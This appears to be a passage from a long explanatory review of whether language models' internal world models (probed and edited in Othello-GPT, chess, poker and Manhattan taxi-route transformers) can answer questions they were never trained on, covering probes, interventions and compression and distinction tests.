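# Whether language models' internal world models answer questions they were never trained on

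## What it means for a model to represent a world, and to answer a new question about it

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary text the tokens are words or pieces of words, but they can also be the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights over many sequences to make the token that actually came next more probable. A network trained on moves or turns receives only those sequences, without the board or the street plan.

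Researchers have found that many language models have an internal state that tracks what the data describe, such as the position on a game board, the location of a city, or who holds what in a story. This state is usually called a world model. It is less clear what the state can be used for. A model might represent the board in a form it can use only to pick a legal move, or in a form it could also use to answer a question it was never trained on, such as which player has more pieces along the edge.

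### A world with five cells

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write this as

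h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP,

where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP, a small network that acts on one position at a time, transforms it. The running total h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, also known as the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on a world small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands on a line of cells; take the version with five. It starts in cell 1, and at each step it moves left, stays put or moves right, choosing with equal probability among the moves that keep it on the line. The network sees only the moves. Since no illegal move ever occurs, the agent's cell is always 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. After right, right, stay, left, right it stands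 in cell 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The correct probabilities for the next move are these:

| Agent's cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three middle rows are identical, so the model needs only three groups to produce its final output: left end, middle, and right end. Vafa and colleagues call this grouping the next-token coarsening of the state. Two states are in the same group exactly when they allow the same next tokens.

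A perfect next-token prediction does not reveal whether the agent is in cell 2 or cell 3, but later predictions depend on the difference. After one move left, an agent that started in cell 2 is in cell 1 and cannot legally move left again, while an agent that started in cell 3 is in cell 2 and can. Any two of the middle cells lead to different legal moves in this way after a single move. So the network must be able to compute the exact cell from the sequence, or its later predictions will go wrong.

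A recurrent network carries one summary forward and has no access to earlier tokens, so that summary must preserve the difference between cells 2 and 3. A transformer can attend to every earlier move, so it could discard the exact cell at the end of each step and count again at the next one. It can therefore make perfect predictions with a final hidden state that either merges cells 2 and 3 or keeps them apart.

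### Reading and editing hidden states

To find out which it is, researchers have to look inside the model. The standard tool is a probe, a small predictor that they train on hidden states with known labels (here, the true cell) and then test on new ones. A linear probe computes Wh + b, which gives each label a score equal to a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h plus a constant, and picks the label with the highest score.

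A probe's high score can overstate what the network represents, because the probe also learns during training. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels carry no linguistic structure, so the probe can succeed on this control task only by memorizing them. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's 0.1-point gain on parts of speech is poor evidence about ELMo, given how much the probe could have memorized.

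The other common baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's basic word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe identified the part of speech correctly 96.3% of the time, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Random weights also carry information forward in a large transformer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a strong disturbance to the hidden states of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from every stage of training. Before the model had any training, a probe at the end of the prompt identified the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels.

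Even a probe that beats both baselines shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change a hidden state during a run and observe the output. One kind erases information. If a probe reads a property along the direction w, replacing the hidden state h with h − (hᵀw/‖w‖²)w removes the component of h along w. Another kind, patching, copies in the relevant part of the hidden state from a run on a different input. If the output changes as the edited fact implies, the network was probably using that information. If the output doesn't change, the result is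 harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may have used a redundant copy stored elsewhere.

Decoding and intervention give different results in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. A probe could read the count from the last layer's activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but editing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, edits changed the answer even though the probe could barely read the count there.

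Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may push the hidden state to values that no real input produces. This can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. The model then produces the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted such pathways in language models and found that interventions tuned by optimization tend to end up using them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions showed almost no reliance on such pathways (0.8% at most). This risk is a reason to check heavily optimized edits, but hardly a reason to distrust interventions in general.

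### When a hidden state counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists several and then describes Jacob Andreas's scale, which sorts models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table answers only the queries in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions. A gravitational simulator can also predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

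Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can check. It concerns the representation of states, as on a map, and sets aside the simulation of actions. Write W for the world and α for the process that turns it into data. Cut the network in two, so that f₁ takes the data to a hidden state and f₂ takes the hidden state to the output. The hidden state contains a world model M if there is a readout g, from hidden states to M, and a description φ₁, from the world to M, such that

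φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

The equation holds when two ways of getting from the world to M agree. The first is to describe the world directly. The second is to turn the world into data, run the data through the first part of the network and read the result off the hidden state. On the line, α gives the moves, φ₁ gives the agent's cell and g is the probe.

Both g and φ₁ have to be simple in a sense fixed beforehand. For example, g might have to be linear, and φ₁ something a person can state. Without that limit the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could do all the computing itself. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb. Accurate predictions alone don't establish a world model, since a program can predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences without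 containing one.

Four further terms rule out trivial cases or narrow the claim:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple readout works on the raw input. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Statistics of which words occur near which already contain a rough linear picture of some geography and social facts, so finding a linear map of cities inside a language model does not prove that the network worked it out.
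- It is *emergent* if no equally simple readout recovers it from the output. A network whose job is to state the sentiment of a review will of course represent sentiment.
- It is *causal* if the output, or some aspect of it, depends on it. Li and colleagues' example is a network that other researchers trained to continue Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment, and holding that neuron at zero or one made the continuations negative or positive. If the world model settles the whole output, it is causally complete.
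- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system.

In the five-cell line, the cell is a sum over the moves, which a linear readout can compute from the raw input, so the world model is not learned in this sense, however well a probe does. It does count as emergent in an ideal network, because the output is the same in cells 2, 3 and 4, so no readout could tell them apart from the output.

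A causal world model may still serve only one purpose. Mitchell remarks that a map is a tool for a user, and that it remains unclear what the user is inside a brain or a machine. When a researcher reads the agent's cell with a probe, the researcher has supplied a user from outside the model. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation *deployable* for a context if it plays a causal part in the model's response to that context, and *inert* otherwise. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. The same representation can therefore be deployable for predicting the next move but inert for answering which cell the agent is in.

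### Five tests

Most of the evidence on whether a world model can answer new questions comes from five kinds of test.

The decoding test checks whether an outside probe can read the state of the world from the network's hidden states. If the probe does much better than the baselines, the information is present in an accessible form, but the network may or may not use it. A failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot express.

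The intervention test checks whether editing the represented state changes the trained output in the right way. If an experimenter edits the hidden state from cell 3 to cell 1, the probability of a left move should fall to zero. A pass shows that the network can use the representation for the task it was trained on. But an edit from cell 3 to cell 2 shouldn't change the next-move probabilities, so an edit that works perfectly looks the same as one that does nothing. The test therefore cannot detect exactly the distinctions that next-token coarsening discards, unless the experimenter follows the predictions for another move or two. In a transformer, even those later predictions can be misleading, because later positions may recompute the cell from the unedited moves.

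The unfamiliar-input test keeps the question the same but uses an unusual input. For a taxi model, this could be a forced detour. On the line, one could put the agent in cell 5 and have it stay there sixty times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁸ under the random rule, and then check that the network still assigns no probability to a move to the right. Success suggests that the network's tracking follows the rules of the world and doesn't depend on the sequence being typical. But the network is still doing the task it was trained on, so success is not direct evidence that it can answer a different question.

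In the new-task test, researchers give the model a few examples, or a little fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), and see whether it can now say "cell 2" or "cell 3". The amount of training must be small, because with enough labelled walks a network could learn to count moves from scratch. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at how a model extrapolates from few examples. Many rules fit those examples, and which one the model adopts depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to adopt one kind of rule over another. Suppose the examples label walks ending in cell 2 "yes" and walks ending in cell 3 "no". A model that builds on the exact cell will extend both labels to new walks, while one that builds on the three coarse groups has no basis for telling cells 2 and 3 apart.

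Passing shows that the network can use the state in a new way with some help. To settle whether the answer depends on the world model, researchers have to intervene on it during the new task and see whether the answer changes. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) do this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, and they measure building a representation separately from using it in prediction. If the network fails, the state may be missing, or it may be present but the training too brief for the network to learn to use it.

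The report test asks for the fact in words, so it applies only to models that have language. A correct report shows that the model has some route to the answer, but not necessarily through the representation that the probe found, because the model may be recalling a sentence from its training data. A model can also report incorrectly even when a probe decodes the fact almost perfectly. When Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo which of nine sentences they had disturbed, an early checkpoint answered at chance, 11.1%, while the probe was right 98.3% of the time. The finished base model reached 89.6%, but its score dropped to 37.7% when they disturbed it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so one bad result does not show that a model is generally unable to report.

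### Which questions count as new

For a small model with known data, "never trained on" has a definite meaning. The networks on the line saw sequences of three tokens, none of which names a cell. Anyone can inspect the data and confirm that the question "cell 2 or cell 3?" never occurred. One can also work out that the training objective never rewards naming the cell, even though predicting later moves correctly depends on it. Small models are informative because they can be tested with a new question about information that was already relevant to their training task.

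Neither step is easy for a model trained on the web. Outsiders often cannot see the training data, which are too large to read anyway. Millière and Buckner describe how test questions and their solutions get into training sets because people copy and discuss them online, and how filters that look for matching strings can miss paraphrases. They cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems from outside its training data than its reported results suggested. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic puzzles about false beliefs, but did poorly when another researcher varied the puzzles slightly. A question such as whether Lyon lies north of Marseille is even harder to check. The answer could be in the training text, word for word or paraphrased, or it could follow in one step from a table of latitudes, and we cannot tell which from a correct reply.

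Researchers can get around this by inventing the world. Lepori and colleagues, for instance, assign common words at random to the points of a grid and describe the grid only through a walk in the prompt, so the model cannot have seen that arrangement in training. This gives "new" a clear meaning again, but the experiment then tests a state that the model built within a single prompt, which it may handle quite differently from what it learned in training.

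## Othello: reading and editing the board inside a model

Othello is a game for two players on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A move puts a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the state of the board. The disc on D3 may have flipped several times since it was placed, and the sure way to find its colour is to replay the game.

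In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on such lists. Their model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves. In effect, the model was trained only to predict which moves are legal next. The tokens don't indicate that E3 and E4 are neighbours or that discs have colours.

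On new games, the model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on only about 140,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues also trained a model on games that never open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

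### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error of at least 20.4% at every layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained copy.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by the probe results, because a nonlinear probe might have learned to replay the game from a compressed copy of the moves. The probes did poorly on the untrained network, which answers part of the objection. But training may have packed the moves into a form that is easier to replay, so the probe results alone couldn't show whether the model itself represented the board.

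### Editing one disc

Li and colleagues then changed the board inside the model. They took a partial game, chose one square and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They did not change the list of moves or the network's weights. Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers bring in information from earlier moves that still fits the old board. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

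The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal one. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every seventeen cases. The unedited model averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

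Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model can't have memorized the right moves for these boards, since they never occur in its training data. The later layers must compute which moves are legal from the contents of particular squares.

Li and colleagues also mapped which discs a predicted move depends on by editing the squares one at a time. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that make the move legal. The championship model, which had the same architecture but had to predict strong players' moves, also relied on many other discs, as one would expect if those players choose moves by looking at the whole board.

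### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the black and white labels.

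The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p is +1. A linear probe can add m and p but not multiply them, so any weight on m that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

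The linear black-and-white probes, which were right on 75% of squares, may have been detecting little more than which squares were occupied. Averaged over a game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every occupied square but assigned the colours at random would be right on about 73% of squares.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports this with a tougher baseline than an untrained network. Garg trained predictors on a summary of the moves that recorded which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, but left out all flips. These predictors still got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for a linear black-and-white probe on the model. With the relative labels, the predictors reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The probe's extra accuracy comes from flips, so the model must be computing them.

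Nanda and colleagues take this as a general warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. A person watching the game sees black and white discs, but the legality of a move depends only on whose discs they are, and the model represents the board in the terms its training task uses. This could also matter for new questions. A linear readout can recover whether the player to move owns E4, but to determine whether E4 is black, the model would have to combine that representation with whose turn it is.

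The relative code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the hidden state at each layer, with no step-by-step search. Because the directions are fixed, there is less reason to worry than with optimized edits that the edits work through a pathway the model never normally uses. They worked about as well as the earlier ones and could also erase a disc. The table gives the average errors per test case.

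| Edit | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, stepwise search (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Mitchell changed her mind after the linear result. She and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

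### A readable board that the model does not use

A linear probe can also succeed where editing fails. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller Othello models, the smallest with one layer and one attention head. That model still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from one-layer models about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where it got 90.8% of squares right.

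They then tested whether the models used this board. They took two possible moves from the same position, edited the hidden state after the second move to match the board after the first, and checked whether the predictions resembled those that follow the first move. In the one-layer models, the edit made no real difference. In the full-sized model, edits worked best in the middle layers and failed in the last two, even though the probe was near its most accurate there (99.5%). A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

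In a one-layer model, the board can be read but doesn't affect the choice of move, probably because it forms too late in the computation. Li and colleagues had already noted that after an edit in the deepest layers, a model has too little computation left to turn a new board into new moves. After the only layer of a one-layer model, just the final conversion to probabilities remains.

### One copy of the board

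An edit could also fail, or work for the wrong reason, if the model kept several copies of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for extra copies. They trained a linear probe for each square on the hidden states at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on new games. A probe that chooses among three labels depends on two directions in the hidden state. They removed the hidden state's components along those two directions, and a new probe trained on what was left was 33% accurate, which is chance for three labels.

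At that layer, the linearly readable information about a square lies along two directions, since the retrained probe would have found a second linear copy. Any later part of the network that reads the square linearly must therefore read those same directions, whatever it uses the answer for. This supports the possibility that the board can serve several purposes. The retrained probe was linear and read one layer, so it could have missed a nonlinear copy or a copy at another layer or token. The test also measured only what a probe could recover after the removal, not how the removal affected the model's moves.

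The codes for different squares have something in common as well. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these out of shared parts. Their probe has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. It turns the hidden state into a matrix B and scores every combination as

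score(square, label) = rᵀBf.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half the parameters of the separate linear probes. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board, clearly more than in two control probes that didn't use the model's hidden states. So the model's internal representation reflects the layout of the board, even though the tokens didn't encode that layout.

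Edits through the shared parts left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. However, they tried many edit strengths for each test case, which makes success more likely. They decline to claim that the model builds the board from square and label vectors. A code with shared parts would make it easier to answer a question such as who owns more discs along the edge, but the model may be unable to use those parts even though a probe can factor the code into them.

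### A board built from many local rules

In 2024, student researchers analyzed Othello-GPT and reported that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell describes one of their examples, a neuron that follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This rule and many others like it are sometimes wrong. The students conjectured that the model adds up many such rules, each covering a small part of the board, and that the errors mostly cancel.

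A transformer's design makes this plausible. A person replays a game one move at a time and updates the board after each. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model would need about one layer per move to do the same, or up to 60, and it has eight. It therefore has to work out many changes in parallel.

Mitchell compares this bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well with many corrections. She thinks such a bag isn't easy to use for answering questions and wouldn't transfer to, say, a 10-by-10 board.

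Work by Singh and colleagues suggests that this is compatible with a board state that controls the model's moves. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Under a typical rule, a neuron fires when one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the empty square legal.

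To check that the neurons do what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones tied to a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is far from complete, and they infer that the model has other mechanisms they haven't found.

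These rules take the board as input. When Singh and colleagues gave decision trees the model's own board, read off along the probe directions, instead of the true one, the trees did about as well. Other rules, like the A4 one, write to the board. The model can therefore use one set of local rules to build its board and another to pick legal moves from it, and editing the board between those steps will still change the moves.

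The bag of heuristics seems to rule out a single compact procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board. I would separate two of Mitchell's worries, because a messy way of computing the board need not make the finished board hard to use. A weighted sum is enough to read any square, however many rules went into computing it. The worry about novel situations is stronger, since rules that are right only most of the time can fail together on an unusual game.

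Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, from about move 30, the model often has the right moves at an earlier layer than it has the whole board right, so it probably has shortcuts that don't need the full board. Edits to late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability on illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Their linear probes could also distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify three ways of breaking the rules, but the researchers made no edits to test whether the model uses that information. The championship model looks more brittle, and Cao and colleagues cite evidence that it can treat the same board differently after different openings.

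### Chess and poker

Othello might be an unusually easy case, because its rules are simple and random games can be generated without limit. Edits to the model trained on championship games had given poor results, which raised the possibility that a model needs artificial data to form a usable internal board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written character by character. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified which of 13 possible contents a square had for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

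To test editing, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the hidden state, as if the piece had left the board. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the new board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, so it was less clean than the best Othello edits.

The chess model represents the players' skill, which the board does not show but which helps predict their next move. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the hidden state raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only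 from 69.6% to 72.3%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that random openings look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves unless the edit corrects it. Here too, the model uses what it has inferred, in this case skill, to predict moves, which is the task it was trained on.

Poker adds hidden cards, so even a perfect player can only estimate the state of the game. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. With the other players' cards hidden, a nonlinear probe's estimates of the chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulation.

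The chess results show that a model can use an internal board outside Othello, and without being trained on random games. The evidence from poker is much weaker. The signal was strongest in the earliest layers, where a nonlinear probe may be computing much of the answer itself. Kamel and colleagues also didn't edit the model's internal state, so it is still unknown whether a poker model uses its estimates the way the board-game models do.

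### Discs that make no difference to the next move

Researchers judged edits to the model's internal Othello board by the moves it predicted next. Lee and colleagues kept only edits that changed the set of legal moves, since no other edit should visibly affect the next prediction. But at any point in a game, some discs could change colour without making any move legal or illegal. Next-token coarsening groups the boards before and after such a change together, even though one player may have more discs on the first and the other player more on the second.

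A researcher can read all those discs with a probe and count them, but none of these edits tested whether Othello-GPT could use its own board to output who is ahead. The model's 60 tokens all stand for squares, so testing this would require a new output and some fine-tuning.

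## Manhattan taxi routes: does the model have a street map?

Two Manhattan intersections can allow the same turns, and next-token coarsening then treats them as one place. The difference appears only later in the route, when a turn that is possible after starting from one intersection would run into a building after starting from the other.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this idea and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes. They concluded that the models were far from having the real street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of the same models and found an accurate map.

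### Training on turns

Vafa and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off in Manhattan to a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A training sequence gives the origin and destination, lists the turns as compass directions such as N or SW, and closes with an end token. It doesn't include the intersections in between, so a model has to infer the taxi's location from the turns.

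They made three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each:

- *Shortest paths* take the shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* do the same after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would (31 million routes).
- *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take random legal streets for up to 100 moves. The destination is wherever the walk ends (91 million routes).

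All three models produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of the origin-destination pairs they had not seen in training, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The models also did well on the usual tests for a world model. Almost every top prediction was a legal turn, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

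### Why legal turns prove little

To explain why they distrusted these scores, Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a column is a legal move as long as it has space. A "model" that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened in the game, contains no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, no column fills up until late in the game, so the model's prediction is legal in more than 99% of states.

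Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, it also accepts exactly the legal longer sequences. Perfect next-token prediction would therefore be enough to recover the right set of states, but a model can be nearly perfect on single tokens and still be far from recovering them.

Their remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states. It implies that for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one but not from the other. On the five-cell line, "left" is legal from both cell 2 and cell 3, but "left, left" is legal only from cell 3. The *boundary* between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and that distinguish the two only at the last token. A test of whether a model separates two states should therefore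 use continuations from their boundary, however long they are.

### Compression and distinction

The *compression* test checks whether the model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. For the taxi models it works like this:

1. Pick a state, which consists of a current intersection and a destination.
2. Find two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
3. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, using only tokens to which it gives a probability above 1%.
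4. Feed the same continuations to the model after the second route. The pair passes if every token again has a probability above 1%.

The score is the share of pairs that pass. A single rejected turn in 30 continuations is enough to fail a pair.

The *distinction* test takes routes to two different states and compares the model's boundary between them with the true one. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own separations that are correct. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts every move in every position, so its recall is zero. It would still get a perfect score on the compression test, so both tests are needed.

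| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it also treats two routes to the same state as if they led to different states. This error appears only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared just the next turn, the model's compression, the share of same-state pairs it treats as the same, was 100%.

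These numbers depend on the minimum probability at which a turn counts as accepted. With a threshold of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the random-walk model's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall drops to 0.11. With a threshold of one in ten, compression is 0.16 and distinction recall is 1.00. The 0.50 therefore means little on its own, but the conclusion still holds because none of these thresholds gives a perfect score on both measures.

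In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticize this threshold as ad hoc and search for counterexamples instead. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each one play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 made illegal moves. The model trained on ten million random games made one in 97.2% of its games against this opponent, compared with 67.3% against an opponent that made random legal moves and 17.2% against one that played the model's own top-ranked moves. A model can thus look quite reliable in the games it would itself produce and still make illegal moves in others.

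Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to maximize the error of a board probe. It did worse than random play against that model, at 54.1%, and they conclude that in most of their models the board a probe decodes has no causal effect on the prediction. However, their probes read the last layer, where edits to Othello models fail even when edits to earlier layers work, so this isn't strong evidence against a usable board earlier in the network.

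### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by a model's routes. They had the model produce a route for each of 6,400 random origin-destination pairs. An algorithm then put the intersections at their real locations, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map was a tangle. Some streets were labeled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

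Routes from a model with a correct map might yield the same reconstruction if the model made a few random mistakes. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and randomly relabelled turns as often as the model made errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. The model's errors are therefore not random, though they could still come from a systematic fault in how it uses a correct map.

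The detours test how the models handle unfamiliar input. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. When they replaced 10% of turns at random, the shortest-path model's success rate fell from 99% to 8%, and the noisy shortest-path model's fell from 96% to 3%. The random-walk model still completed every route. When they replaced 75% of turns, it completed 74% of routes if the replacements were random, and 51% if each replacement was the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

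Models trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and replacing 1% of its moves at random cut its share of valid games to 66%. The model trained on random games scored 0.98, and at least 96% of its games stayed valid even with half the moves replaced. Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 usually accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

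### A map inside the random-walk model

Apart from the probe, all of this evidence comes from outputs. Beckmann and colleagues studied the hidden states of the 48-layer model trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting direction is a code for that intersection. They determined where the model places the taxi by finding the average closest to the model's hidden state. At layer 18, for 99.6% of intersections, this method gave the correct location in at least 90% of visits on new rides.

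The earlier probe had also scored 99% on this model, so the more important result is an intervention. Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but requiring a different turn to reach it. When the taxi arrived at the first, they subtracted that intersection's code from the hidden state at layer 11 and added the code of the second. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases with the codes of random intersections. In a larger run, the edit worked in more than half the test cases for 94% of intersections.

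A list of places is not yet a street map, which also has to show where each street leads. Two further tests addressed this:

- A probe for each compass direction predicted the code of the intersection that a turn would reach. It was right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of its training, including for turns that the taxi never took.
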